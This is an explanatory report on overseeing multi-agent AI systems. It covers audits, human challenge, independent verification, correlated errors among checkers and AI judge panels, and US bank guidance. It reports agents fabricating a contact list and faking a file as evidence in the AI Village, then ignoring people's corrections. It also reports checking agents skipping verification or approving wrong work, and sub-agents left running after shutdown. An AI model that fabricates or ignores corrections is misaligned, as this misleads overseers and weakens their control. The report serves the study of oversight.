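# Human challenge and independent verification as oversight of deployed multi-agent AI systems

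## What technical audits of multi-agent systems check and what they can miss

Human challenge and independent verification are two ways of overseeing AI systems that are already in use. At a human challenge point, a named person must question the system's work and can stop or change it. In independent verification, a second party or tool checks a result without relying on the reasoning or evidence behind it. Both supplement the technical audit, which uses tests, logs and documents to examine an AI system against stated criteria. In a multi-agent system, two or more AI agents pass work or messages to each other, or act in a shared environment. Human challenge and independent verification are of particular interest for these systems because they can fail even when every agent passes its own tests.

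*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* defines an agent as a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, together with software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database or a web browser, observes the outcome and plans again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote the report at Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. It is a framework, not an experiment, and draws on existing research and talks with companies to set out how groups of agents fail, which conditions make each failure more likely, and who can do something about it.

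An insurer might handle home claims with four agents. An intake agent reads the claim form and its attachments and fills in a record. A triage agent classifies the record by type and urgency. An assessment agent compares it with the policy and decides what the insurer owes, and a payment agent sends the money. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task, result or instruction to the next. The insurer is the agents' principal, the person or organisation they act for.

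Companies run staged systems roughly like this one, though usually simpler. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents across business functions on purpose. In their customer-facing systems, often only one agent was active at a time, and the full original context was passed along with the task, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. The failures described below are possible in this kind of system, but public data on how often agents fail in production is scarce, so their frequency is mostly unknown.

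### What an audit examines, and when

An auditor of the claims chain would probably start by giving each agent a batch of claims with known answers and counting the errors. The auditor might add red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. Next, the auditor would check the logs, which should let an investigator reconstruct who passed what to whom. The auditor would then review permissions, such as which agent can open medical files and which can move money, and finally the documents, such as the description of each agent's role and the name of the person responsible for it.

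An audit that checks each agent's permissions separately can find no errors and still miss a fault. Suppose the auditor confirms that the triage agent has no permission to send money. The triage agent can still ask the payment agent, which does have permission, to send it, and the payment agent may treat the request as a legitimate instruction. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Both agents' permissions are correct, and the fault is in which requests the payment agent accepts from the triage agent.

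*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) observes that most audits happen after deployment and focus on a system's outcomes. It contrasts them with assurance, a term from accounting, in which evaluators also examine how people design, build and run the system, and repeat the evaluation throughout the system's life. Other researchers use "audit" for both, as the paper notes. Its own assurance method has only early support, from trials on two real systems and interviews with six experts.

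Who does the audit also matters. The insurer's own staff can access all the data but may have a reason to want the system to pass. Outside auditors have less at stake in the result but may not get to see what they need.

### Why agents that each pass can fail together

Suppose each of the four agents handles 95% of claims correctly when its input is correct, their errors are unrelated, and no agent repairs an earlier one's mistake. The chain then gets 0.95⁴ of claims right, or about 81%. An auditor could calculate that from the four separate test results, but could not learn from them how an agent handles input that contains another agent's error, because the testers gave each agent only error-free input.

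One error can pass through every handoff. For example, a storm damages a roof on 28 May, and the owner's policy begins on 1 June. The intake agent overlooks the date on the form and enters the date of the repairer's inspection, 3 June, as the date of damage. The triage agent receives a complete record and routes it as an ordinary storm claim. The assessment agent approves the claim because 3 June falls within the policy and the amount is under the limit. The payment agent receives an approved claim with valid account details and pays it. The insurer has paid for damage that happened before the policy began, even though three of the four agents behaved exactly as they had in testing.

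Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. It is more likely when agents pass each other free text, when they share an underlying model, and when nothing compares the final output with the original task. One of their main remedies is the structured handoff, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing a paragraph. In their illustration, a travel-booking agent that receives an empty field for the departure airport stops and asks, whereas an agent reading a free-text request assumes that the traveller leaves from head office. Structured handoffs help with missing information, but they would not have caught the error in the roof claim, because the date field contained a plausible date. Checking the proposed payment against the original form might have caught it.

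There is some evidence that later agents are poor at catching earlier mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of three agents: a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Adding a checker at the end of a chain evidently does not guarantee that errors will be caught, since this chain already had a critic. Reid and colleagues also cite Cemri and colleagues, who traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents.

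The insurer might respond by having three assessment agents vote on each claim. This can produce false consensus, where agents agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the agents must decide whether a ceiling stain came from the storm or from a slow leak. If each agent is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of the three is right 97.2% of the time. If all three run on the same model and misjudge the same photographs, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single agent. The log would show the same three votes for storm damage in both cases. Such shared errors appear to be common. In a test of over 350 models by E. Kim, Garg and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues also cite, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

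Agents can also arrive at a false consensus by influencing each other. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and in a group the models tend to move towards whatever answer the others seem to favour. If the second assessment agent sees the first one's vote, and the third sees both, an early mistake gains support with each vote. Hiding the votes until all are in helps with this, but it doesn't correct a blind spot that the three agents already share.

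Gradual drift is harder to locate because there may be no single wrong step. Suppose the assessment agents share a file of notes on how to interpret the policy, which covers "sudden" water damage. One agent approves a claim for a pipe that leaked for two days and records the decision. Another reads the note, treats a four-day leak as similar enough, and records that. Some weeks later, the file supports paying for leaks that lasted a month. Each decision was close to the one before it, so an auditor who compares decisions with the notes will find them consistent. The auditor would have to compare the decisions with the policy itself to detect the drift.

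Reid and colleagues describe a real case in which agents accepted a fabrication as fact because of a shared file. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest, agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then treated the file's existence as proof that the list was real. Over four days, each spent more than eight working hours looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. This is a single anecdote about models that are now old. But the fabrication spread even though the group mixed models from different developers, which is a standard remedy for shared blind spots.

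### Changes after the audit, and the cost of realistic tests

An audit describes a system at one point in time. Afterwards the insurer may add an agent or connect a new tool, and the notes file keeps growing. Agents also adapt to one another's outputs, so the system's behaviour can shift even if nobody modifies it.

The set of agents in a system can also change. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers: those where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations share agreed rules, and those where agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The claims chain looks like the first tier, but if a policyholder files a claim through a personal AI agent, the system then includes an agent that the insurer can neither test nor switch off, and the insurer may not notice. Reid and colleagues warn specifically about this misclassification.

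Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole assembled system for long enough that slow failures have time to develop, but they acknowledge that this is difficult. If each of the four agents can be in any of ten conditions that affect the outcome, such as having a long or short history or receiving a good or bad input, there are 10,000 combinations. The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers need repeated runs, and thirty runs per combination would total 300,000. A fifth agent would multiply that figure by ten. In practice, testers simplify the system, so the one they test differs from the one in use.

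Auditors can use fewer resources by starting with a few agents in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and injecting faults at the handoffs, such as a corrupted record, a delayed reply or a missing agent. For example, an auditor could put a wrong date into the roof claim and see where it went, which the four separate tests had not shown.

### Two supplements that answer different questions

At a human challenge point, a person asks whether anyone should accept the work at all. Independent verification repeats a particular check in a different way.

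Verifying the roof claim could mean looking up the storm in weather records, or running a second tool on the original form without showing it the intake agent's record. Either check could find the 28 May date. A second agent that rereads the intake agent's record could not, because the only date in that record is 3 June, so the source of each check's evidence matters more here than the number of checks.

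A challenge point, by contrast, might be a claims manager who has to look at every payment above some amount. If the payment waits until the manager accepts or rejects it, the challenge point is also an approval step. The manager can ask questions that rechecking dates would not raise, such as why a repairer nobody had heard of last month now accounts for a fifth of all storm claims. But a manager who sees only the agents' summary will see the same date the payment agent saw, 3 June.

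Human challenge and independent verification therefore depend on each other. If verification finds a discrepancy but nobody has the authority to act on it, the payment still goes out. A manager without separate evidence has little basis for a challenge except suspicion, which automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny) tends to weaken.

### "Effective challenge" in US bank guidance

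Banking regulators set out a version of this idea in 2011. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), dealt with the quantitative models that banks use to value assets or measure risks. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. The regulators said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. In the insurance example, a manager whose bonus rises with the number of claims closed has the wrong incentives. One who cannot interpret a policy lacks competence, and one whose superior routinely overturns their refusals lacks influence.

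SR 11-7 also included checks close to independent verification, under other names. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened, and benchmarking compares them with estimates from alternative sources. Staff who validated a model were generally supposed to have no responsibility for building or using it and no stake in whether it was found valid.

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and explicitly extends it to a model's whole life, from development to monitoring. Challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. Other parts are looser. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year; now the frequency varies with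 the model and its use. The regulators also state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

More importantly for agents, a footnote excludes generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) and agentic AI from the scope because they are novel and changing fast. A bank that ran something like the claims chain would have to rely on its general risk management, because the document that defines effective challenge would not apply to the system. The OCC (2026) said the regulators planned to request information about banks' use of such AI. By October, regulators were asking banks how they limit, monitor and approve what agents do, and how they would shut agents down, according to Reuters reporting in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

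The OCC then addressed agents directly in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners issued on 4 November. The title is the term that US federal agencies now use for AI. For uses with serious consequences, the framework focuses on whether the people in charge have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). These criteria resemble the competence and influence described in the 2011 letter. The framework also includes independent review under the heading of assurance, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. But it creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

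Banking therefore offers a good definition of effective challenge and a long history of using it, but much less measurement of its results. The 2011 letter and the 2026 revision both rely on supervisory experience, and neither reports how many errors effective challenge has caught.

### Where the checks can go

Either kind of check can take place during design, at release, in daily operation, when the model or tools change, after an incident, or at retirement.

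At the design stage, a challenger can ask whether a step needs an agent, since a fixed sequence of instructions to a model is often enough. A verifier can find out which agents share an underlying model before anyone relies on their agreement. Kim and colleagues point out that problems are typically easier and cheaper to fix at this stage.

Under the 2026 bank guidance, validation generally comes before a model's first use, and a bank that cannot wait should consider restricting the model or watching it more closely. To validate the claims chain, a verifier could run old claims with known outcomes through all four agents together. A named person would then decide whether the results justify going live.

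In daily operation, agents make decisions faster than people can read them. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible or unusual, and capping each reviewer's load. They also recommend inserting known faults into the review stream and measuring how many the reviewers catch, which amounts to a seeded-error test.

Audit findings should be rechecked when a system's model or tools change. A vendor can update the model inside the assessment agent without any action by the insurer. Steptoe notes that, under the OCC framework, validation at a single point in time may not be enough when updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications alter a system's behaviour.

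After an incident, someone with the authority to stop the agents and reverse their actions is needed first. Verification comes later and can easily stop too soon. If the insurer discovers the roof error, it should look for every other claim in which an inspection date was recorded as the date of damage. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes a similar idea in the OCC framework, under which a bank may identify everyone affected by an AI error, assess the harm to each, and independently verify that it has put things right.

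When an agent is retired and shut down, sub-agents it launched can keep running with nobody in charge of them. A person can sign off the list of what should have stopped, while a separate search for live processes and working passwords establishes whether it did. SR 11-7 had banks keep recently retired models in their inventories.

At any of these stages, the value of an extra check depends on how many faults it catches that the audit or the automatic test missed, which its total number of catches doesn't show. Suppose testers plant 20 wrong dates among the claims and the automatic tests flag 12 of them. A reviewer who flags the same 12 adds nothing. If the reviewer flags 12 but six of those are among the eight that the tests missed, the reviewer adds six, and both miss the other two. In a real incident, nobody planted the faults, so people usually learn what a check caught but have to guess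 how much it missed.

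## How independent checkers fail together: 27 programs and panels of AI judges

If two unrelated checkers each miss 10% of faults, both should miss the same fault only 1% of the time. A third such checker would bring that down to 0.1%. Hardware engineers have long relied on this arithmetic, since physical parts tend to wear out at unrelated times. In the late 1970s computer scientists extended it to software under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The benefit depends on the versions making unrelated mistakes, and for some years many people who worked on the idea assumed that they would.

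### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson carefully tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program reads a set of radar points, works out fifteen mostly geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had already rewritten the specification to address ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment.

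Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Every student got a different set of tests, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all the versions. Then all 27 versions ran on one million random inputs. For each input, a version had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, and it failed if any of them differed from those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

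The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times in a million. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been unrelated, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the pairs are more striking than the total. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs. An Irvine program, written on the opposite side of the country, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been unrelated, the two programs would most likely never have failed on the same input.

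Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one shared fault, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the chosen point is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Faults found in only one program included slips such as typing the wrong array index. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one hypothesis, that compilers and tests remove random slips but leave misconceptions behind. If so, the faults that survive an audit will be more correlated than those present before it.

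### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment over the following years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer each objection in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, so the debate is easiest to follow from their side.

Critics mainly objected that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, with no required development method and far too few acceptance tests (200). They also pointed to an experiment at UCLA, which used stricter rules and found very few identical faults among its six programs.

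Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, and that the resulting average failure rate, 0.0007, was lower than any published for a UCLA experiment. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. Two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated in the code, and a voter compares only their outputs. Nobody had statistically tested whether the UCLA programs failed independently.

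Their other evidence was a NASA follow-up, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its 20 programs were written at four universities using a development method close to UCLA's, and the team included Kelly, one of the critics. It also found that failures were not independent. This seems to answer the complaint about method, but it doesn't answer the complaint about students and small programs, which also applied to the UCLA work.

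Joseph argued that a voting system produces a wrong answer only when the errors match. If three programs fail in three different ways, there is no majority, and the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a missile system which gives no answer has still failed. Joseph's distinction still matters for oversight, because a case can be sent to a person when checkers disagree, whereas a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation.

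Redundancy greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, although the experiment is sometimes remembered as proof that redundancy is useless. When they grouped the versions in threes and took majority votes, failures fell from about 700 in a million to about 40. The programs' individual failure rates imply that unrelated errors would have brought the figure to about one in a million, almost 40 times lower than the observed result.

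### The same specification, forty years later

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. The study produced 69 programs using five agent tools, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed a screen of 200 tests, and more than half of the 48 never failed in a million further tests. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

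Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of this overlap came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle covers the points, so the programs wrongly reported that they did not fit. The typical affected program failed on about 419 inputs in a million, so 200 random tests would have roughly an 8% chance of revealing the mistake.

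Majority votes among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong support for using the method. The average is a bit misleading, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387. Voting removes that kind of fault almost completely, since the other two programs outvote the bad one. Voting doesn't help when two of the three share the circle mistake, and nearly a third of all possible triples still failed, most of them on about 419 inputs.

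### Why checkers that never meet still fail together

The students did not copy from each other, so the overlap must have another cause. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already proposed one in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*: some inputs are hard for everyone.

For any input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Researchers call θ the difficulty function. Two programs chosen separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

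chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average failure rate. A variance is never negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and the two rates match only if every input is equally hard.

Consider the insurer's claims, with checkers in place of programs. Suppose 90% of faulty claims are clean documents, where each checker misses the fault 5% of the time, and 10% are smudged scans, where each misses it 55% of the time. Each checker then misses 10% of all faults. Two checkers both miss 0.25% of the faults in clean documents and about 30% of those in smudged scans, or 3.25% of all faults. That is more than three times the hoped-for 1%, even though the checkers share no code, training or information.

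Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people develop by deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

chance that both fail = pA·pB + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance can be negative. Suppose smudged scans are hard only for checker A, while an equally large group of faulty claims, those with handwritten notes, are hard only for checker B. With the same miss rates of 5% and 55% as before, each checker still misses 10%, but together they miss only 0.75%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* also derives this possibility. Redundancy can therefore still be useful, but the checkers have to find different things difficult as well as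 work separately.

The theory explains overlap much better than it predicts it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because it is hard to estimate how much difficulty varies in a real system. Researchers therefore usually measure the overlap directly, without estimating the difficulty function.

### Two formulas for the overlap

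The usual measure is the error correlation, r, which is 0 when two checkers' misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, use two formulas based on it as groundwork for a common-cause model of audits. If checker A misses a fault with probability pA and checker B with probability pB, then

chance that both miss = pA·pB + r·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

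This formula rearranges the definition of correlation. The first term is the result if the checkers were independent, and the rest is the amount added by their overlap.

With both miss rates at 10% and r at 0.39, the price is 0.39 × 0.09, or about 3.5%, and the total is about 4.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, checker A misses 100. An unrelated checker B would catch 90 of those, but this one catches only about 55. The value 0.39 comes from a panel of AI judges that were wrong about a third of the time, so applying it to checkers with a 10% miss rate is an illustration and not a measurement. (In the example with the smudged scans, r works out at 0.25.)

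A check can also be useless when r is moderate. The Virginia program with 323 failures and the Irvine program with 936 have an r of about 0.59, because the Irvine program failed on many inputs that the Virginia program handled correctly. But the Irvine program also failed on every input where the Virginia program did, so using it as a check would have caught none of the Virginia program's errors.

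For a group of n checkers with average correlation r, the effective number of checkers is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging more measurements makes the result steadier, but more slowly when the measurements are correlated. The effective number is how many independent checkers would give an equally steady average. It equals n when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.39 nine checkers are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to about 2.5, and adding more never brings the total to 2.6.

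### Nine judges, ten judges and 350 models

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers or choose the better of two. Some have a panel of judges vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their majority answer counted as correct.

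The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

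Some of this correlation may reflect a shared convention rather than error. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, and the judges tended to answer "contradiction" too readily. Models that share a stricter convention than most annotators use will be marked wrong on the same items. The distinction makes little practical difference to an overseer, because the judges' agreement is uninformative whether they share a blind spot or a convention.

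Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, a higher figure than Kohli's, with an average correlation of 0.21. The ten judges were five small models, each given two different prompts, and they chose the better of two replies on 1,133 items. Having one more judge than Kohli does not explain the difference, since ten judges at Kohli's correlation would still be worth only 2.2. The difference comes from the lower correlation, which probably has a lot to do with how good the models are. Weak judges make many haphazard mistakes that don't coincide, while strong judges make fewer mistakes, a larger share of which are on items that are hard for all of them.

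Hossain and colleagues' other panels fit that explanation. The figures below cover the same 400 pairs of replies. The three leading models are GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three leading models from three companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
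| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number of judges indicates how much extra confidence their agreement should give. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority is right, and in the table, the panel with the fewest effective judges had the most accurate vote. When three leading models agree, they are probably right, mainly because any one of them is probably right.

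The 0.56 should also be treated with some caution, because if a reference answer is mistaken, every good judge will appear to fail on that item together. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the reference answers and found that r barely moved, but they did this with the ten weaker judges. For judges that are wrong only 8% of the time, a few bad reference answers could account for a substantial part of the shared errors.

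*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. The 60% figure is an average over pairs drawn from 71 models, on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, so guessing among them would produce a match 33% of the time. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the average was 42%, against 13% for guessing. These percentages cannot be used as r in the formulas, because they cover only the cases in which both models are already wrong. They are relevant to Joseph's point about voting, because when the wrong answers differ, somebody at least has a chance to notice.

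Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and size. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, most of the weaker models scored too high, because their mistakes counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same ones.

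### From judging text to checking actions

These judges all received the same complete text and picked an answer. None of them checked what an agent had done, and the studies counted every wrong answer as an error. An overseer of agents cares mostly about missed faults and can tolerate quite a few false alarms. A panel's misses could be more or less correlated than its errors overall.

The evidence each checker sees probably matters more. For the wrong date in the roof claim, r is effectively 1 among checkers that read only the intake agent's record. A checker with its own evidence can differ from the agents in what it sees as well as in how it reasons, so its correlation with them might be much lower than the correlation among the judges in any of the panels.

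Studies of students, coding agents and several kinds of AI judge have all found that separate checkers fail together much more often than chance would predict. The same is probably true of checkers of agents' actions. The values of r reported here (0.21, 0.39 and 0.56) depend on the models and the task, so an organisation that wants to know r for its own checkers will have to measure it.

### Would another vendor's model help?

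An obvious remedy is to have a different company's model do the checking. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems, then simulated majority votes among three versions. Voting achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would allow when one model wrote all three versions, and 44% when different models wrote them. Prompting a model to reason step by step or find an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on inputs at the edge of what the problem allows, where a second check would be most useful.

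Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as models from one company (0.40). This doesn't necessarily contradict Nogueira and colleagues, who compared different models with repeated attempts by the same model. Together, the studies suggest that adding a second model is better than running the first one again, and that it may not matter much which company made the second model.

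Mixing strong and weak models had a larger effect. The errors of leading models and small open models had an average correlation of only 0.07. Suppose a leading model is wrong 8% of the time. Adding another leading model, at r = 0.56, leaves both wrong on about 4.8% of items. Adding a small model that is wrong a third of the time, at r = 0.07, leaves both wrong on about 3.6%. The weaker checker therefore misses fewer of the leading model's errors. But it would also disagree with the leading model on about 35% of items, compared with 6 or 7% for another leading model, and somebody has to settle those disagreements.

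Using a judge with a different output format does not guarantee different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", which return only probabilities over a fixed list of answers, whereas ordinary language models reason and write text. On items where a decision model called Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The figure for the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, was 86.5%, which is perhaps less surprising because Perplexity built it from a language model. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to the language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Part of the overlap may again reflect conventions that the human raters never wrote down.

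### Fixed rules and people

A fixed-rule check, such as a line of code that compares two dates, shares no model with the agents. It gives the same result every time for the same input, so its misses are predictable. But it catches only the errors its author thought to check for. For example, a rule that the date in the record must match the date on the original form would have stopped the roof claim, but a rule that the date of damage must fall within the policy period would have passed it, because 3 June is within that period.

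People who write rules can also share the misconceptions of the people or models they are checking. Knight and Leveson describe a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that test writers will make the same mistakes that programmers commonly make. The circle fault in the coding-agent experiment got through 200 tests simply because the inputs that trigger it are rare.

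People are the remaining candidate for an independent checker. A person shares no software with an AI system, but as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, the two can still miss the same hard cases, and the 1986 experiment is evidence that people's mistakes overlap with each other's. Kohli gives human annotators effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three datasets, about twice those of the AI panel. This comparison favors the humans because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of the annotators chose, so a mistake that most of them made could never count as an error.

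### Can an imperfect AI checker still make people safer?

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that the usual way of testing AI for safety work gives the wrong answer because it tests the AI alone. Its immediate target is LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models can identify laboratory hazards. The benchmark's creators concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy, partly because they scored below 70%. Radpour replies that the people already working in laboratories get tired, overlook one thing while concentrating on another, and grow used to small violations. A language model does none of this, so even a mediocre one may catch hazards that people miss.

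In Radpour's main example, a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, so adding the AI cuts missed hazards from 20% to 6%. For a tired person who notices only 50%, adding the AI cuts them from 50% to 15%.

Those figures assume that the person and the AI miss hazards independently, which the experiments with programs and judges give reason to doubt. If their errors had the same correlation as those of Kohli's judges, 0.39, they would both miss about 13% of hazards. That is twice Radpour's figure, but still well below the 20% the person would miss alone. As long as the person keeps noticing 80%, the AI reduces the number of missed hazards for any correlation below about 0.76. Radpour's main claim, that a checker can be worth having despite a poor score, therefore holds even with a good deal of correlation.

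The gain is more vulnerable to a change in the person. Someone who relies on the AI may look less carefully, a form of automation bias that Radpour acknowledges. If the person's own detection rate fell from 80% to 50%, and their errors had a correlation of just 0.2 with the AI's, about 19.6% of hazards would get past both, nearly as many as the 20% the person would have missed alone at full attention. The person also has to act on the AI's warnings. If they ignored half of them, they would let through 13% of hazards instead of 6%, even with full attention and errors unrelated to the AI's. A mediocre checker that raises many false alarms makes people more likely to ignore its warnings, but Radpour treats false alarms as mere friction.

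Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is evidence that combining a person with an AI can work, but it doesn't show whether their errors were unrelated. Radpour says future tests should measure how often the person and the AI together detect a hazard, how correlated their errors are, and how often the person acts on what the AI reports.

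A seeded-error test could measure all three. Researchers might plant 200 hazards and have people and the AI search for them separately. At Radpour's detection rates, both would miss about 12 of the same hazards if their errors were unrelated, and about 26 if they were correlated at r = 0.39. Another group of people would then search with the AI's warnings visible, which would show how many warnings they acted on and whether they still found the hazards the AI missed.

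## Checking agents, proof checkers and human sign-off inside agent pipelines

Many multi-agent systems include a checker. For example, one agent writes a program, a second reviews it, and the first tries again if the reviewer objects. This check runs on every task, so it could catch errors before an auditor or manager looks at the work. How much it catches depends largely on what the checker can compare the work with.

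### How often agents' own checks fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) produced a catalogue of failures that many later studies use. They collected 1,642 traces (full records of a run) from seven multi-agent systems. Expert annotators developed the categories by reading about 150 of these traces. Several annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model used the finished definitions to label the full collection, and its agreement with the human labels was somewhat lower, at 0.77.

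About 32% of the recorded failures were in coordination between agents, and about 24% were in verification. The rest came from the system's design, such as agents disobeying the task's instructions. The verification failures include stopping too early (6%), skipping all or part of a check (8%) and approving work that was wrong (9%). One run can contain several failures, so these percentages are not shares of runs. Better checking could help with more than 24% of the failures, since a good final check would also catch mistakes that began elsewhere.

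The percentages are rough. An earlier version of the study put coordination at 37% and verification at 21%, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reanalysed the traces and found that 95% of the 597 from one system, AG2, show no change of speaker. Another 30 come from a system with no handoffs between agents. More than a third of the collection therefore contains no visible handoff, which makes the coordination figure hard to interpret. Labels from AI models are also unstable. In *MAESTRO* (2026), AI judges given the same answers disagreed about the type of failure.

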